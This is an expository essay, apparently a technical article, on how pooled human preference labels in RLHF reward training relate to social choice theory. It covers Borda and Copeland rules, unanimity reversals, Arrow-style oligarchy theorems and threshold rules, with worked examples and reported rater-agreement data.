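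This time a finite best fit exists. The data treat $a$ and $c$ symmetrically around $b$, so we can set $r(b)=0$, $r(a)=t$ and $r(c)=-t$. The Borda equation for $a$ becomes

$$\sigma(t)+\sigma(2t) = 0.83+0.67 = 1.5$$

and its solution is $t \approx 0.756$.

| Pair | Raters who rank it | Expected share of labels | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 2 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 2 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
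| $a$ over $c$ | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The model's most confident prediction is for $a$ over $c$, the pair the raters said least about. Its predictions for the other two pairs are less confident than the labels. This is unavoidable on a single scale, because $a$'s lead over $c$ must equal its lead over $b$ plus $b$'s lead over $c$. Matching the two shares of 0.83 would require predicting 0.96 for $a$ over $c$, where the labels show 0.67, so the trained model matches none of the three shares exactly.

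Counting a tie as half a win for each answer produces the same shares, and so the same fit. More labels won't help either, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data with every pair sampled equally.

The last stage of training magnifies the distortion. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, the final model's probability of writing an answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta = 5$, training multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by about 44 and of $a$ against $c$ by about 1,900.

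Pooled labels also don't show whether raters are indifferent or divided. If the labels on a pair split evenly, every rater may be choosing at random, or half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one, but two per rater can, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences vary. A rater who settles a gap by choosing at random looks the same as an indifferent one in this respect, so asking many people one question each loses the most information about gaps.

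### Taking a majority before fitting

Many developers collect several labels for each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. The Borda derivation still applies, but every share is now 0 or 1, so an answer's average share depends only on how many other answers it beats by a majority. This number is its Copeland score, named after a rule that Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by three to two, so blue comes first.

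*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on majority labels implements Copeland's rule when every rater ranks every answer. The resulting ranking respects unanimity and puts any answer that beats all the others by a majority in first place. However, a three-to-two vote counts as much as a five-to-zero vote. Copeland's rule still violates independence, because an answer's score depends on its results against third answers.

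Majority labels can turn gaps into a Condorcet cycle, the classic paradox of majority voting, even when the raters' orderings never conflict. This is worse than misplaced confidence. In the three-rater example with coin flips, $a$ always beats $b$ and $b$ always beats $c$, by at least two labels to one. On the remaining pair, there is a one in four chance that both coin-flippers pick $c$. The majorities then form a cycle, with $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$. Each answer has one win, and the fit gives all three the same score. Rules that leave a pair unranked when too few raters support either side can avoid creating a majority from coin flips.

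Xiao and colleagues also ask why ordinary training works as well as it does if it ignores majorities. They answer that developers usually pay only one rater per comparison. If exactly one rater labels each pair of answers to a question, every share is again 0 or 1 without any voting, so Borda's rule and Copeland's rule coincide. Under this assumption, they prove that an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward, and that if the labels form a ranking, the reward reproduces it.

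But a "majority" here is one rater, so the theorem doesn't establish what most people would have said. In the colour example, suppose the developer draws a rater at random for each of the three pairs. Blue, the majority's favourite, wins both of its comparisons with probability $0.6 \times 0.6$, or 36%. Red comes first more often, winning both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colours score the same.

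The theorem also requires a label on every pair, so it doesn't cover unobserved pairs, and the paper allows ties to be broken either way. A rater with a gap would have to choose arbitrarily, and that choice would become the majority view. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of keeping labelling costs down, and recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several raters per pair.

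### How a fitted reward can overrule everyone

When each answer can have any score, as assumed so far, the fit satisfies unanimity. If every rater ranks $y$ above $z$, then $y$ does at least as well as $z$ against every third answer and always beats $z$ directly, so its Borda score is higher. This remains true if raters settle their gaps by coin flip.

A real reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and computes the score from those, so it can't score each answer independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, and shows that the best-fitting reward can reverse a preference that every rater shares.

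This version of their example has two features and six answers, three of which are slightly altered copies of the others. Two raters rank answers by the sum of the features, and a third prefers answers with less of the first feature.

| Answer | Features | Value to two raters | Value to third rater | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| $u'$ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.93 |
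| $v$ | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| $v'$ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.47 |
| $w$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $w'$ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

All three raters rank $w'$ above $w$, and they agree on no other pair. The fitted reward ranks $w$ above $w'$.

The model has only two weights, and the comparisons between distant answers, such as $u$ and $w$, almost entirely determine them. Weights of about 0.46 on the first feature and 0.02 on the second fit those disputed pairs best. Moving from $w$ to $w'$ loses a little of the first feature and gains a little of the second, so the reward falls. Getting this pair right would slightly worsen the fit on the other fourteen pairs, and the loss function doesn't treat unanimous pairs specially.

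Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any loss function in a broad convex family, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss. It can happen even when the developer has every rater's complete ranking, so missing labels aren't the cause. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some weighted sum can produce it, training on majority labels will find that ranking. But no rule that uses only which side has the majority can guarantee unanimity for linear rewards, because it can't distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

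The repair builds the ranking from the top, considering only weights that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that at least one such set of weights would rank first, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills each later place the same way. This satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency, provided that each rater's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features. That condition excludes raters with gaps, because a weighted sum ranks every answer.

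Reversing a unanimous preference may matter little with many raters, because they rarely all agree on a pair. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) argue in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it matters more when the "raters" are a few principles in a constitution. A reversal would then give the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

### Would a more flexible reward help?

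Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function doesn't guarantee that the best fit will respect unanimous preferences. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct a set of answers on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the size of the weights.

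The polynomial construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ answers for degree $d$, so eight answers are enough to make a quadratic misrank a pair on which all raters agree. The raters disagree about every other pair. Hollender and Kraiczy first work out the ideal scores with the two answers in the unanimous pair placed at the same point. They position the other answers so that a linear function produces exactly those scores, and use enough of them that no other polynomial of degree at most $d$ does. Then they move the two answers slightly apart, in a direction that both kinds of rater consider an improvement but that lowers the linear function's score. The best-fitting polynomial barely changes, so it ranks the pair in the wrong order.

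A sufficiently flexible reward can avoid the problem on a given dataset, but a given reward class will still have the problem on some dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size. We can't tell from the constructions how often ordinary data look like this.

More detailed features also have a drawback. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that don't distinguish between different answers. The agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no single scale can reproduce, even with perfect features.

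They illustrate this with three answers in a cycle, each beating the next in two thirds of labels. If the features can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the model must give each a 50% chance of beating the other, although the third wins in two thirds of labels. With better features the model can tell all three apart, but it still can't fit the whole cycle. On any scale, the leads around a loop must add up to zero, while matching the labels would require three leads of $\log 2$, which add up to about 2.08. As the features improve, the theoretical lower limit on the embedding loss falls, while the limit for the agreement cost tends to rise. In their experiments with synthetic data and with people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, total avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

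Gaps can make labels impossible to fit exactly with one scale, even without a cycle. In the three-rater example with coin flips, the leads that would match the labels are $\log 5$ for $a$ over $b$, $\log 5$ for $b$ over $c$, and $\log 2$ for $a$ over $c$. Going around the loop gives $\log 5 + \log 5 - \log 2$, or about 2.53, which is further from zero than in the Condorcet cycle. A model with one scale therefore fits these raters slightly worse than the cycle, with an extra loss of about 0.062 per comparison against 0.057, even though the raters are compatible and only leave some pairs unranked.

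### Measuring and repairing the failures

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much a linear reward must be adjusted to satisfy the axioms. They let each answer's score differ from the weighted sum by its own correction, called slack, and require every unanimous preference and every majority preference to hold by at least a small margin $\eta$. Where majorities form cycles, they drop enough majority preferences to break the cycles but keep all the unanimous ones. They then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest total slack that meets these conditions.

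A solution always exists, because slack alone can produce any ranking. The total slack needed for $m$ answers is at most about $\eta m^2/4$, or $4\eta$ for four answers, and the worst cases need at least half that amount. If the minimum total is zero, some linear reward satisfies the conditions without slack. A positive minimum is harder to interpret, because a linear reward might still rank every pair correctly, but by less than the required margin.

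Each slack value is tied to a particular answer in the dataset, so slack can't be used to score new answers. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore use a second program that also penalises the weighted sum's mistakes, and they deploy only the weighted sum. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine project, where groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. With 500 topics, an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.51% of the majority and unanimous preferences, while the new method reversed 1.39%. For unanimous preferences alone, the reversal rate fell from 2.24% to 0.44%.

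These are the best figures on how often the failure occurs in real data, and they suggest that ordinary training overrules unanimous groups occasionally and majorities quite often. But the researchers counted reversals on the same preferences they used for fitting, after removing any that they had dropped to break cycles. The test therefore shows that better weights exist for these statements, and leaves open whether those weights would rank new statements better. (The paper also reports a wrong value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which is possible to correct without losing the theorem.)

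### Is the problem just poor data coverage?

Hollender and Kraiczy are more hopeful and propose changing the comparisons while keeping the usual training method. In their account, disagreement among raters limits how large the scores can grow, so the fit prioritizes the comparisons that affect the loss most. These point in common directions in feature space or join answers that are far apart. In the example with six answers, $u$ and $w$ are exactly a hundred times further apart than $w$ and $w'$. If we rescale all fifteen comparisons to the same length and fit again, $w'$ moves above $w$, as every rater wanted.

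Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for linear rewards, the best fit respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs no one has compared, if at least two raters differ and the comparisons have equal length and cover every direction uniformly. Uniform coverage isn't enough without equal lengths. Developers can equalise lengths by rescaling, but uniform coverage may require reweighting the data or collecting more, and the paper doesn't yet establish how much would be enough. Even perfect coverage doesn't make the reward follow majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should, because a strict majority rule would flip the whole reward when one side's share went from 49% to 51%.

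This is a good reply to the unanimity failures, which depend on the mix of comparisons, but it helps less with raters who have gaps. The theorem assumes that each rater ranks answers along a single direction in feature space, and so has a complete ordering. A rater torn between candour and kindness has no such direction, and more comparisons will only collect more random choices. In the three-rater example, the comparisons covered every pair equally and the model could give each answer any score, yet the fitted model was still most confident about $a$ and $c$.

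## What becomes of Arrow's theorem when answers may be left unranked?

Borda's rule and Copeland's rule violate independence. Majority vote on each pair satisfies it but can produce a Condorcet cycle, even when every rater submits a complete ranking. Suppose one rater ranks $a$ above $b$ above $c$, another ranks $b$ above $c$ above $a$, and a third ranks $c$ above $a$ above $b$. Then majorities of two to one put $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$, and $c$ above $a$.

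Arrow's theorem shows that every rule has some fault of this kind. It concerns raters who each submit a complete ranking, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that we might want a rule to meet:

- It accepts any combination of rankings that the raters might submit.
- It always returns a complete and transitive ranking.
- It satisfies unanimity.
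- It satisfies independence.
- It has no dictator, meaning no rater whose strict preferences always become the group's.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. A rule that meets all of them except non-dictatorship therefore has a dictator, and everyone else can affect only the pairs that the dictator considers tied.

The obvious requirement to drop here is that the group ranking be complete. If half the raters rank the blunt reply higher and half the warm one, a group ordering that leaves the pair unranked contradicts none of them.

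### From a dictator to an oligarchy

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, dropped that demand. The raters still submit complete rankings, but the group's ordering may have gaps as long as it is transitive. Weymark proved that some set of raters then forms an oligarchy. If all its members rank $x$ above $y$, so does the group, whatever the other raters think. If two members rank $x$ and $y$ in opposite ways, the group leaves the pair unranked.

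An oligarchy may have one member, who is then a dictator, or include every rater. On a panel of twelve with an oligarchy of three, the other nine can affect the result only on pairs that at least one of the three considers tied.

The proof is short, and it shows what each condition contributes. Eisermann's *Arrovian Juntas* gives a version for raters whose orderings may be incomplete, with unanimity stated in terms of "at least as good as". The sketch below takes the same approach but uses our definition of unanimity.

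A set of raters is decisive for $x$ over $y$ if the group ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever every member of the set does, whatever the other raters think. Unanimity makes the set of all raters decisive for every pair.

A set of raters that is decisive for one pair of answers is decisive for every pair. Suppose a set $G$ is decisive for $x$ over $y$, and take a third answer $z$. Let the members of $G$ rank $x$ above $y$ above $z$, while the other raters put $y$ at the top and rank $x$ and $z$ however they like. The group ranks $x$ above $y$ because $G$ is decisive, and $y$ above $z$ because everyone does, so by transitivity it ranks $x$ above $z$. By independence, that result depends only on the raters' views of $x$ and $z$, and raters outside $G$ could hold any view of them. So $G$ is decisive for $x$ over $z$ too. A mirror-image argument makes $G$ decisive for $z$ over $y$, and repeating these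 steps covers every pair. A developer therefore can't use such a rule to let medical staff settle some pairs of answers to a question while a separate panel settles the rest.

The overlap of any two decisive sets is also decisive. Suppose $G$ and $H$ are both decisive. Let the raters who belong to both rank $x$ above $z$ above $y$. Let those who belong only to $G$ put $z$ last, and let everyone else put $z$ first. Raters outside the overlap may rank $x$ and $y as they like. All of $G$ then ranks $x$ above $z$, and all of $H$ ranks $z$ above $y$, so the group ranks $x$ above $y$. Only the raters in the overlap had to agree about $x$ and $y$, so the overlap is decisive. It can't be empty, because an empty decisive set would make the group rank both $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $x$. With a finite number of raters, the overlap of all the decisive sets is therefore the smallest decisive set, which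 is the oligarchy.

Each member has a veto. Suppose the group ranks $x$ above $y$ although one member, $k$, ranks $y$ above $x$. Let $S$ be the set of raters who do not rank $y$ above $x$. Take a third answer $z$ that everyone ranks below $y$ and everyone in $S$ ranks below $x$. The group ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, so it ranks $x$ above $z$. This holds however the raters outside $S$ compare $x$ and $z$, so $S$ is decisive. But $S$ excludes $k$, who belongs to every decisive set, so the supposition is false.

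Two opposed members therefore prevent the group from ranking $x$ and $y$ either way. The group can't call them tied, either. There could be an answer $z$ that everyone ranks below $y$, but that the member who prefers $y$ to $x$ ranks above $x$. The group would rank $y$ above $z$ because everyone does, so if $x$ and $y$ were tied, it would also have to rank $x$ above $z$, overriding that member's veto. This is the small-improvement argument applied to a group instead of a person.

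The argument so far allows the group's ordering to be incomplete. If we require it to be complete, the oligarchy can't have more than one member, because two members might rank some pair in opposite ways and the group would have to leave that pair unranked. The oligarchy is therefore a single rater, which proves Arrow's theorem.

### Why equal treatment leads to the intersection rule

Suppose the developer wants to treat raters alike, so that swapping two raters' orderings never changes the result. Then if one rater belongs to the oligarchy, all of them do, and every rater has a veto.

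Weymark also strengthened unanimity slightly, so that the group ranks $x$ above $y$ if every rater judges $x$ at least as good as $y$ and at least one ranks it above. The only rule left is then the general form of the intersection rule, under which the group judges $x$ at least as good as $y$ exactly when every rater does. When no rater reports a tie, this rule ranks $x$ above $y$ exactly when every rater does. Eisermann proves that it is also the only rule left when the raters' own orderings may have gaps.

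The intersection rule can leave every pair unranked even when raters never contradict one another, as the example of the three raters shows. For each pair, at least one of them gives no ranking, so the rule ranks none of the three pairs. Eisermann shows that, in general, an oligarchy member who leaves a pair unranked blocks a ranking just as much as one who ranks the pair the other way.

A tie has the opposite effect, because a rater who considers two answers tied leaves the decision to the others. Suppose the interface has no "incomparable" option and records the gaps of raters 2 and 3 as ties. Every rater then judges $a$ at least as good as $b$, $b$ at least as good as $c$, and $a$ at least as good as $c$, with at least one strict preference on each pair. The same rule now returns $a$ above $b$ above $c$. (The ties make the recorded judgments of raters 2 and 3 intransitive, but a rule that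 works pair by pair doesn't require transitivity.) So these raters' judgments produce either a blank ordering or a complete ranking, depending on how the interface records a gap.

Ignoring gaps altogether can make the combined ranking intransitive. Suppose we rank $x$ above $y$ if at least one rater does and no rater ranks $y$ above $x$. For the three raters, this gives $a$ above $b$ above $c$, which looks right. But without rater 1, it ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$ while leaving $a$ and $c$ unranked. By Eisermann's theorem, any other rule that treats raters alike and lets some of them override another's gap will also break a condition on some profile.

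### Calling opposed pairs tied

Amartya Sen had proposed a different treatment of opposed pairs in 1969. Sen's Pareto extension rule ranks $x$ above $y$ when everyone does, and calls the two tied when raters oppose each other. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, compare it with the intersection rule using three raters, who give these rankings:

- $x$ above $y$ above $z$
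- $y$ above $x$ above $z$
- $x$ above $z$ above $y$

All three raters rank $x$ above $z$, and they split two to one on each of the other pairs. The intersection rule puts $x$ above $z$ and leaves the other pairs unranked. Sen's rule also puts $x$ above $z$, but it ties $x$ with $y$ and $y$ with $z$. The result is complete, and its strict rankings are transitive, but its ties are not.

In a paper written in 1969–70 and published in 2014, Allan Gibbard proved that unanimity and independence again produce an oligarchy if the group's ordering must be complete but only its strict rankings must be transitive. When two members of the oligarchy rank a pair in opposite orders, the group now ties the pair instead of leaving it unranked. Unanimity and independence therefore lead to an oligarchy if either completeness or the transitivity of ties is given up, and to a dictator if both are kept.

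For training, treating divided pairs as ties is worse than leaving them unranked. No set of scores can reproduce Sen's result in the example, because if $x$ and $y$ have equal scores, and so do $y$ and $z$, then $x$ and $z$ must be equal too, although all three raters prefer $x$ to $z$. If the divided pairs stay unranked, any scores that put $x$ above $z$ agree with the group's ordering.

Gibbard didn't recommend either kind of oligarchy. He wrote, "A liberum veto oligarchy is a terrible way to govern a large group." (The liberum veto let any single member of the old Polish parliament block its decisions.) A small oligarchy ignores most people, while a large one rarely agrees on anything. The second problem is less serious for reward training the more often raters are unanimous.

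Duddy and Piggins try to soften the veto by letting the group's preference come in degrees. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which $x$ is above $y$ is the share of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$. In the example, $x$ is above $y$ to degree two thirds, and above $z$ to degree 1. A single dissenter can keep a degree below 1 but can't force it to 0.

Whether degrees of preference escape the oligarchy result depends on how transitivity is defined for them. If half the raters rank $z$ above $x$ above $y$ and half rank $y$ above $z$ above $x$, then half prefer $x$ to $y$, half prefer $y$ to $z$, and nobody prefers $x$ to $z$. Duddy and Piggins prove that if the definition forbids two positive degrees from leading to zero in this way, every member of the oligarchy regains a full veto. Pooled labels contain the same shares, which a reward model usually can't reproduce on one scale anyway.

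### When the raters' orderings have gaps too

Weymark's raters submit complete rankings. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, allow gaps in the raters' orderings as well as the group's, and distinguish three kinds of dictator:

- The group's ordering is always identical to a **strong dictator's** ordering, including its gaps and ties.
- If a **dictator** ranks $x$ above $y$, so does the group.
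- If a **weak dictator** ranks $x$ above $y$, the group either does the same or leaves the pair unranked.

Suppose a rule puts the raters in a fixed order and ranks each pair the way the first rater who doesn't report a tie on it does. The rater at the top of the order is a dictator but not a strong dictator, because other raters decide the pairs that this rater considers tied.

Pini and colleagues first show that a rule can satisfy unanimity and independence without having a dictator. The intersection rule is an example. Every rater is a weak dictator under that rule, but this is also true of a rule that leaves everything unranked, so having weak dictators is not much of an objection in itself.

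Arrow's problem returns when the group's ordering must have a single best class or a single worst class. In the first case, all the undominated options, meaning those with no other option above them, are tied with one another. In the second, all the options at the bottom are tied. The ordering may still leave pairs in the middle unranked. Pini and colleagues show that, with at least two raters and three options, every rule that always produces such an ordering and satisfies unanimity and independence has a weak dictator. They extend the result to seven combinations of input and output, which make up the last four rows of this table.

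| Raters submit | The group's ordering must be | Consequence of unanimity and independence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rankings | Transitive, gaps allowed | An oligarchy of some size |
| Incomplete orderings | Transitive, gaps allowed | No dictator needed; the intersection rule qualifies |
| Incomplete orderings | Transitive, with a single best or worst class | A weak dictator |
| Complete rankings | Transitive, with a single best or worst class | A weak dictator |
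| Incomplete orderings | A complete ranking | A weak dictator, who is also a full dictator |
| Complete rankings, with or without ties | A complete ranking, with or without ties | A dictator (four combinations, including Arrow's) |

In the fifth row, the weak dictator becomes a full dictator because a complete ranking leaves no pair unranked. The group must therefore adopt all of this rater's strict preferences.

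Endriss and Grandi strengthen the middle rows by proving that there is a full dictator if the raters' orderings also have a single best or worst class. The argument about vetoes gives the same conclusion without restricting the raters. If an oligarchy had two members, they could rank all the options in exactly opposite orders. The group would then have to leave every pair unranked, but a blank ordering has no single best or worst class, so the oligarchy must have only one member.

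Endriss and Grandi also observe that the focus on best and worst classes is somewhat arbitrary. If raters never submit blank orderings, it is enough to require that the group's ordering is never blank either. They recover a related theorem that Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman published in 1991, in which the group must rank every pair that at least one rater ranks. That sounds like a modest request for a developer to make, and it also produces a dictator. (Endriss and Grandi use a stricter form of independence, under which the group's verdict on whether $x$ is at least as good as $y$ depends only on which raters judge it so.)

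### A reward model is a complete ranking

A reward model scores every answer, so it belongs in the fifth row of the table. Letting raters skip pairs or mark them incomparable makes the data more accurate, but the theorem still applies because the output is still complete. The theorem also requires at least three options, and a reward model meets this requirement even if the dataset contains only two answers to each question, because it scores any answer that the language model could write.

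Reward training on pooled labels has no dictator, so it has to violate another of Arrow's conditions. It violates independence when the reward model can give every answer any score, and it can also violate unanimity when the model's features are limited. A developer who wants to keep both conditions and avoid a dictator has to leave some pairs of answers unranked in the group's ordering, or handle only certain profiles. Pini and colleagues describe profiles on which a form of majority voting works.

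A dictator in this technical sense isn't always a fault. In the role Coyne calls extension, the designers' ordering is supposed to prevail. The theorem is more troubling when raters speak for a population or have authority of their own.

### Choosing only the best answers

A chatbot has to give one answer, so it may not need a ranking of all of them. Pini and colleagues also study rules that take incomplete orderings without ties and return a set of winners. For these rules, unanimity requires that an answer be the only winner if it is every rater's only undominated answer. Monotonicity replaces independence and requires, roughly, that a winner remain a winner if it doesn't fall relative to any other answer in any rater's ordering. A weak dictator is a rater who always has at least one undominated answer among the winners.

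With at least two raters and three answers, any rule that satisfies unanimity and monotonicity has a weak dictator. This can be harmless if many answers can win. For example, a rule might return every answer that is undominated for at least one rater, which makes every rater a weak dictator. But if the rule must return a single winner, that winner is always one of the weak dictator's undominated answers, and the other raters can influence only which one.

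Reward training avoids this outcome by violating monotonicity. In the colour example, blue replaces red as the winner when the two people who rank red first move green to last place, although red doesn't fall relative to green or blue in anyone's ranking.

### Pretending not to know

Pini and colleagues also conclude that if every answer can be the sole winner and no rater can gain by misreporting, then some rater is a weak dictator. This generalises a 1970s theorem by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite about raters with complete rankings.

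The definition of a gain is open to dispute when the outcome is a set of winners and the rater can't compare some of the options. If a rater can't compare $b$ and $c$, for example, Pini and colleagues count it as a gain when a false report changes the winners from $c$ alone to $b$ and $c$, but not when it changes them from $b$ and $c$ to $c$ alone. They acknowledge that theorists have not agreed on how to define a gain for sets of winners.

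Pooled reward training already gives raters an incentive to label strategically, as Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out, and letting raters report gaps gives them a subtler way to do it. In the original colour example, red's Borda score is 0.7 and blue's is 0.6. Suppose the three people who like blue best claim that they can't compare red with green. If the developer records each gap as half a win for each colour, red's share of wins against green falls from 1 to 0.7. Red's score then falls to 0.55, and blue wins.

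Dropping the skipped labels works better here. If each person labels each pair once, red's lead over blue in the fitted reward shrinks from about 0.30 points to about 0.05, but red still comes first. Either way, the false report is hard to detect, because "Blue is best and I can't compare the others" is a coherent ordering that a rater can repeat consistently.

Independence limits this kind of manipulation. Under the intersection rule, a rater's report about red and green affects only the group's ranking of that pair, and no false report can serve the rater better there than the true one. The political scientist Iain McLean, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends independence for this reason: "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability."

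How much strategic misreporting matters depends on who the raters are. A rater who is paid per label and doesn't know how the developer combines the labels has little reason to plan it and little individual influence. An organised group of users rating answers about a political dispute has more reason and more influence. The theorems and the example show that raters can have an incentive to misreport, but not how often they act on it.

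### Is independence too much to ask?

Since reward training already violates independence, developers might reply that the condition is wrong for them. Critics of Arrow's theorem have argued similarly about voting for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as surprising how little has been said in the condition's defence.

Arrow argued that a choice should depend only on preferences we can observe, and that we can't observe preferences about unavailable options. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied that independence excludes much more than that. In the 2000 US presidential election, it requires the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and their opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of the other two. Similarly, a rule that satisfies independence has to ignore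 how many answers a rater places between the warm reply and the blunt one, even though ten answers between them suggests a stronger preference than none.

Another objection is that no useful reward model could satisfy independence if independence forbade learning about one pair of answers from comparisons of others.

But independence restricts how a rule combines the raters' orderings, not how a developer learns them. The developer may predict a rater's view of an unobserved pair from the rater's other comparisons, but if the rater considered the pair and left it unranked, there is nothing to predict. A developer could keep these cases separate by modelling each rater individually, allowing the model to leave pairs unranked, and then combining the predicted orderings pair by pair. The standard fit estimates and combines the orderings in one step, so it fills one rater's gaps with other raters'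 opinions.

Mackie's objection is harder to answer, because other options can carry information about how much a rater cares. But voters in an election face one list of candidates, whereas in reward training the developer chooses which other answers appear and how often. In the colour example, the developer can decide whether red or blue comes first by changing how often green appears, even though that frequency has nothing to do with how strongly anyone feels about red or blue.

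The economist Marc Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, which lets the group's ranking of two options depend on how people rank those two and on which other options each person considers tied with either of them. The group's ranking could then use some more information about raters' preferences without being affected by how often the developer samples a third answer. It is less clear how the condition should apply to raters who leave answers unranked, since they may have few exact ties to report.

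We can also ask raters for grades, as HelpSteer2 did. With an odd number of raters, we can rank answers by their median grade. One answer's median doesn't depend on any other answer's grades, and the rule satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. This rule works only if raters mean roughly the same thing by a grade. If their standards may differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a theorem much like Arrow's applies. Grades also remove the gaps in a rater's ordering, because a rater who can't compare two answers still has to place both on the same scale.

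Independence therefore shouldn't be an absolute requirement for reward training, and a developer can reasonably give it up to learn how much raters care. Ordinary pooled training gives it up without learning this, because the influence of third answers depends on how often they appear.

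## How many raters must agree before one answer counts as better?

A developer who wants to keep independence and treat all raters alike can choose little besides how many raters must agree. Endriss and Grandi consider rules that treat raters alike, decide whether to rank $x$ above $y$ based only on which raters do, and never drop a ranking because more raters come to support it. They prove that every such rule sets a required number for each pair and ranks $x$ above $y$ when at least that many raters do. If the rule also treats all answers alike, the required number is the same for every pair.

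The intersection rule and majority vote are therefore both threshold rules. A threshold rule ranks $x$ above $y$ if more than a fixed share of all raters do. With a threshold of one half, this is majority vote. With two thirds or three quarters, it is a supermajority rule, and when the threshold is so high that only unanimous agreement exceeds it, it is the intersection rule. To keep the counting simple, we assume that raters report no ties, so each rater ranks a pair one way or the other, or leaves it unranked.

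### What unanimity costs

The intersection rule always returns a transitive ordering. If every rater ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, then every rater ranks $x$ above $z$, and so does the group. The rule also never overrides a rater, because the group ranks $x$ above $y$ only when every rater does. But any rater can block a ranking, even by leaving the pair unranked.

Suppose each rater independently takes the prevailing side of a pair with probability $p$. Then $n$ raters are unanimous with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.9$, ten raters are unanimous on about 35% of pairs and fifty raters on about 0.5%. Lower thresholds behave very differently:

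| Raters who must agree | Pairs ranked by ten raters | Pairs ranked by fifty raters |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| More than three quarters | 93% | 99.9% |
| More than nine tenths | 35% | 43% |
| All | 35% | 0.5% |

In a large group, the share of raters on the prevailing side settles close to 90%. Extra raters therefore make it easier to pass a threshold well below 90% and harder to pass one well above it. (With ten raters, "more than nine tenths" already means all of them.)

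Unranked pairs can also make unanimity rare, even when raters never disagree. Participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment left about 3% of comparisons unranked. If fifty raters each independently left 3% of pairs unranked but agreed on every pair they ranked, all fifty would rank the same answer higher on only 22% of pairs.

These forecasts are too pessimistic for large groups because they assume that every pair is equally hard. If raters take the prevailing side with probability 0.99 on half the pairs and 0.81 on the other half, the average is still 0.9, but fifty raters are unanimous on about 30% of pairs instead of 0.5%. Nearly all of those pairs come from the easy half. The number of pairs the intersection rule can rank therefore depends more on how many are close to obvious than on average agreement.

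Measured agreement is near the assumed 0.9 in some datasets and well below it in others. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, two raters judging the same pair of responses gave the same preference label 78.1% of the time. We would expect roughly that rate if each rater chose the more common label with probability 0.88. Ten such raters would be unanimous on a little over a quarter of pairs, and fifty on fewer than 0.2%.

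MultiPref looks worse. With $p = 0.9$, all four raters should agree on 66% of its pairs. Zhang and colleagues held out 500 pairs for testing, and on only 127 of them (25%) did most raters prefer one answer and none prefer the other. Even that count can include pairs that one rater called a tie. The corresponding figure for HelpSteer2 was 298 out of 576 (52%).

Some of the shortfall comes from raters who change their answers when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. When the original preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases. People who report a settled view with probability 0.8 each time would match their earlier answer 68% of the time. Ten such raters would be unanimous on only about 11% of pairs, even if their settled views were identical.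 The sample is small, but it suggests that a strict unanimity rule partly measures how consistently each rater answers.

### Unanimity as a filter

Developers already use near-unanimity to select training data. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), language models judged pairs of corrected sentences, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three votes agreed. Four people then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 pairs on which the models had split two to one. They agreed with one another, and with the models, more often on the kept pairs, so the filter picked out clearer comparisons.

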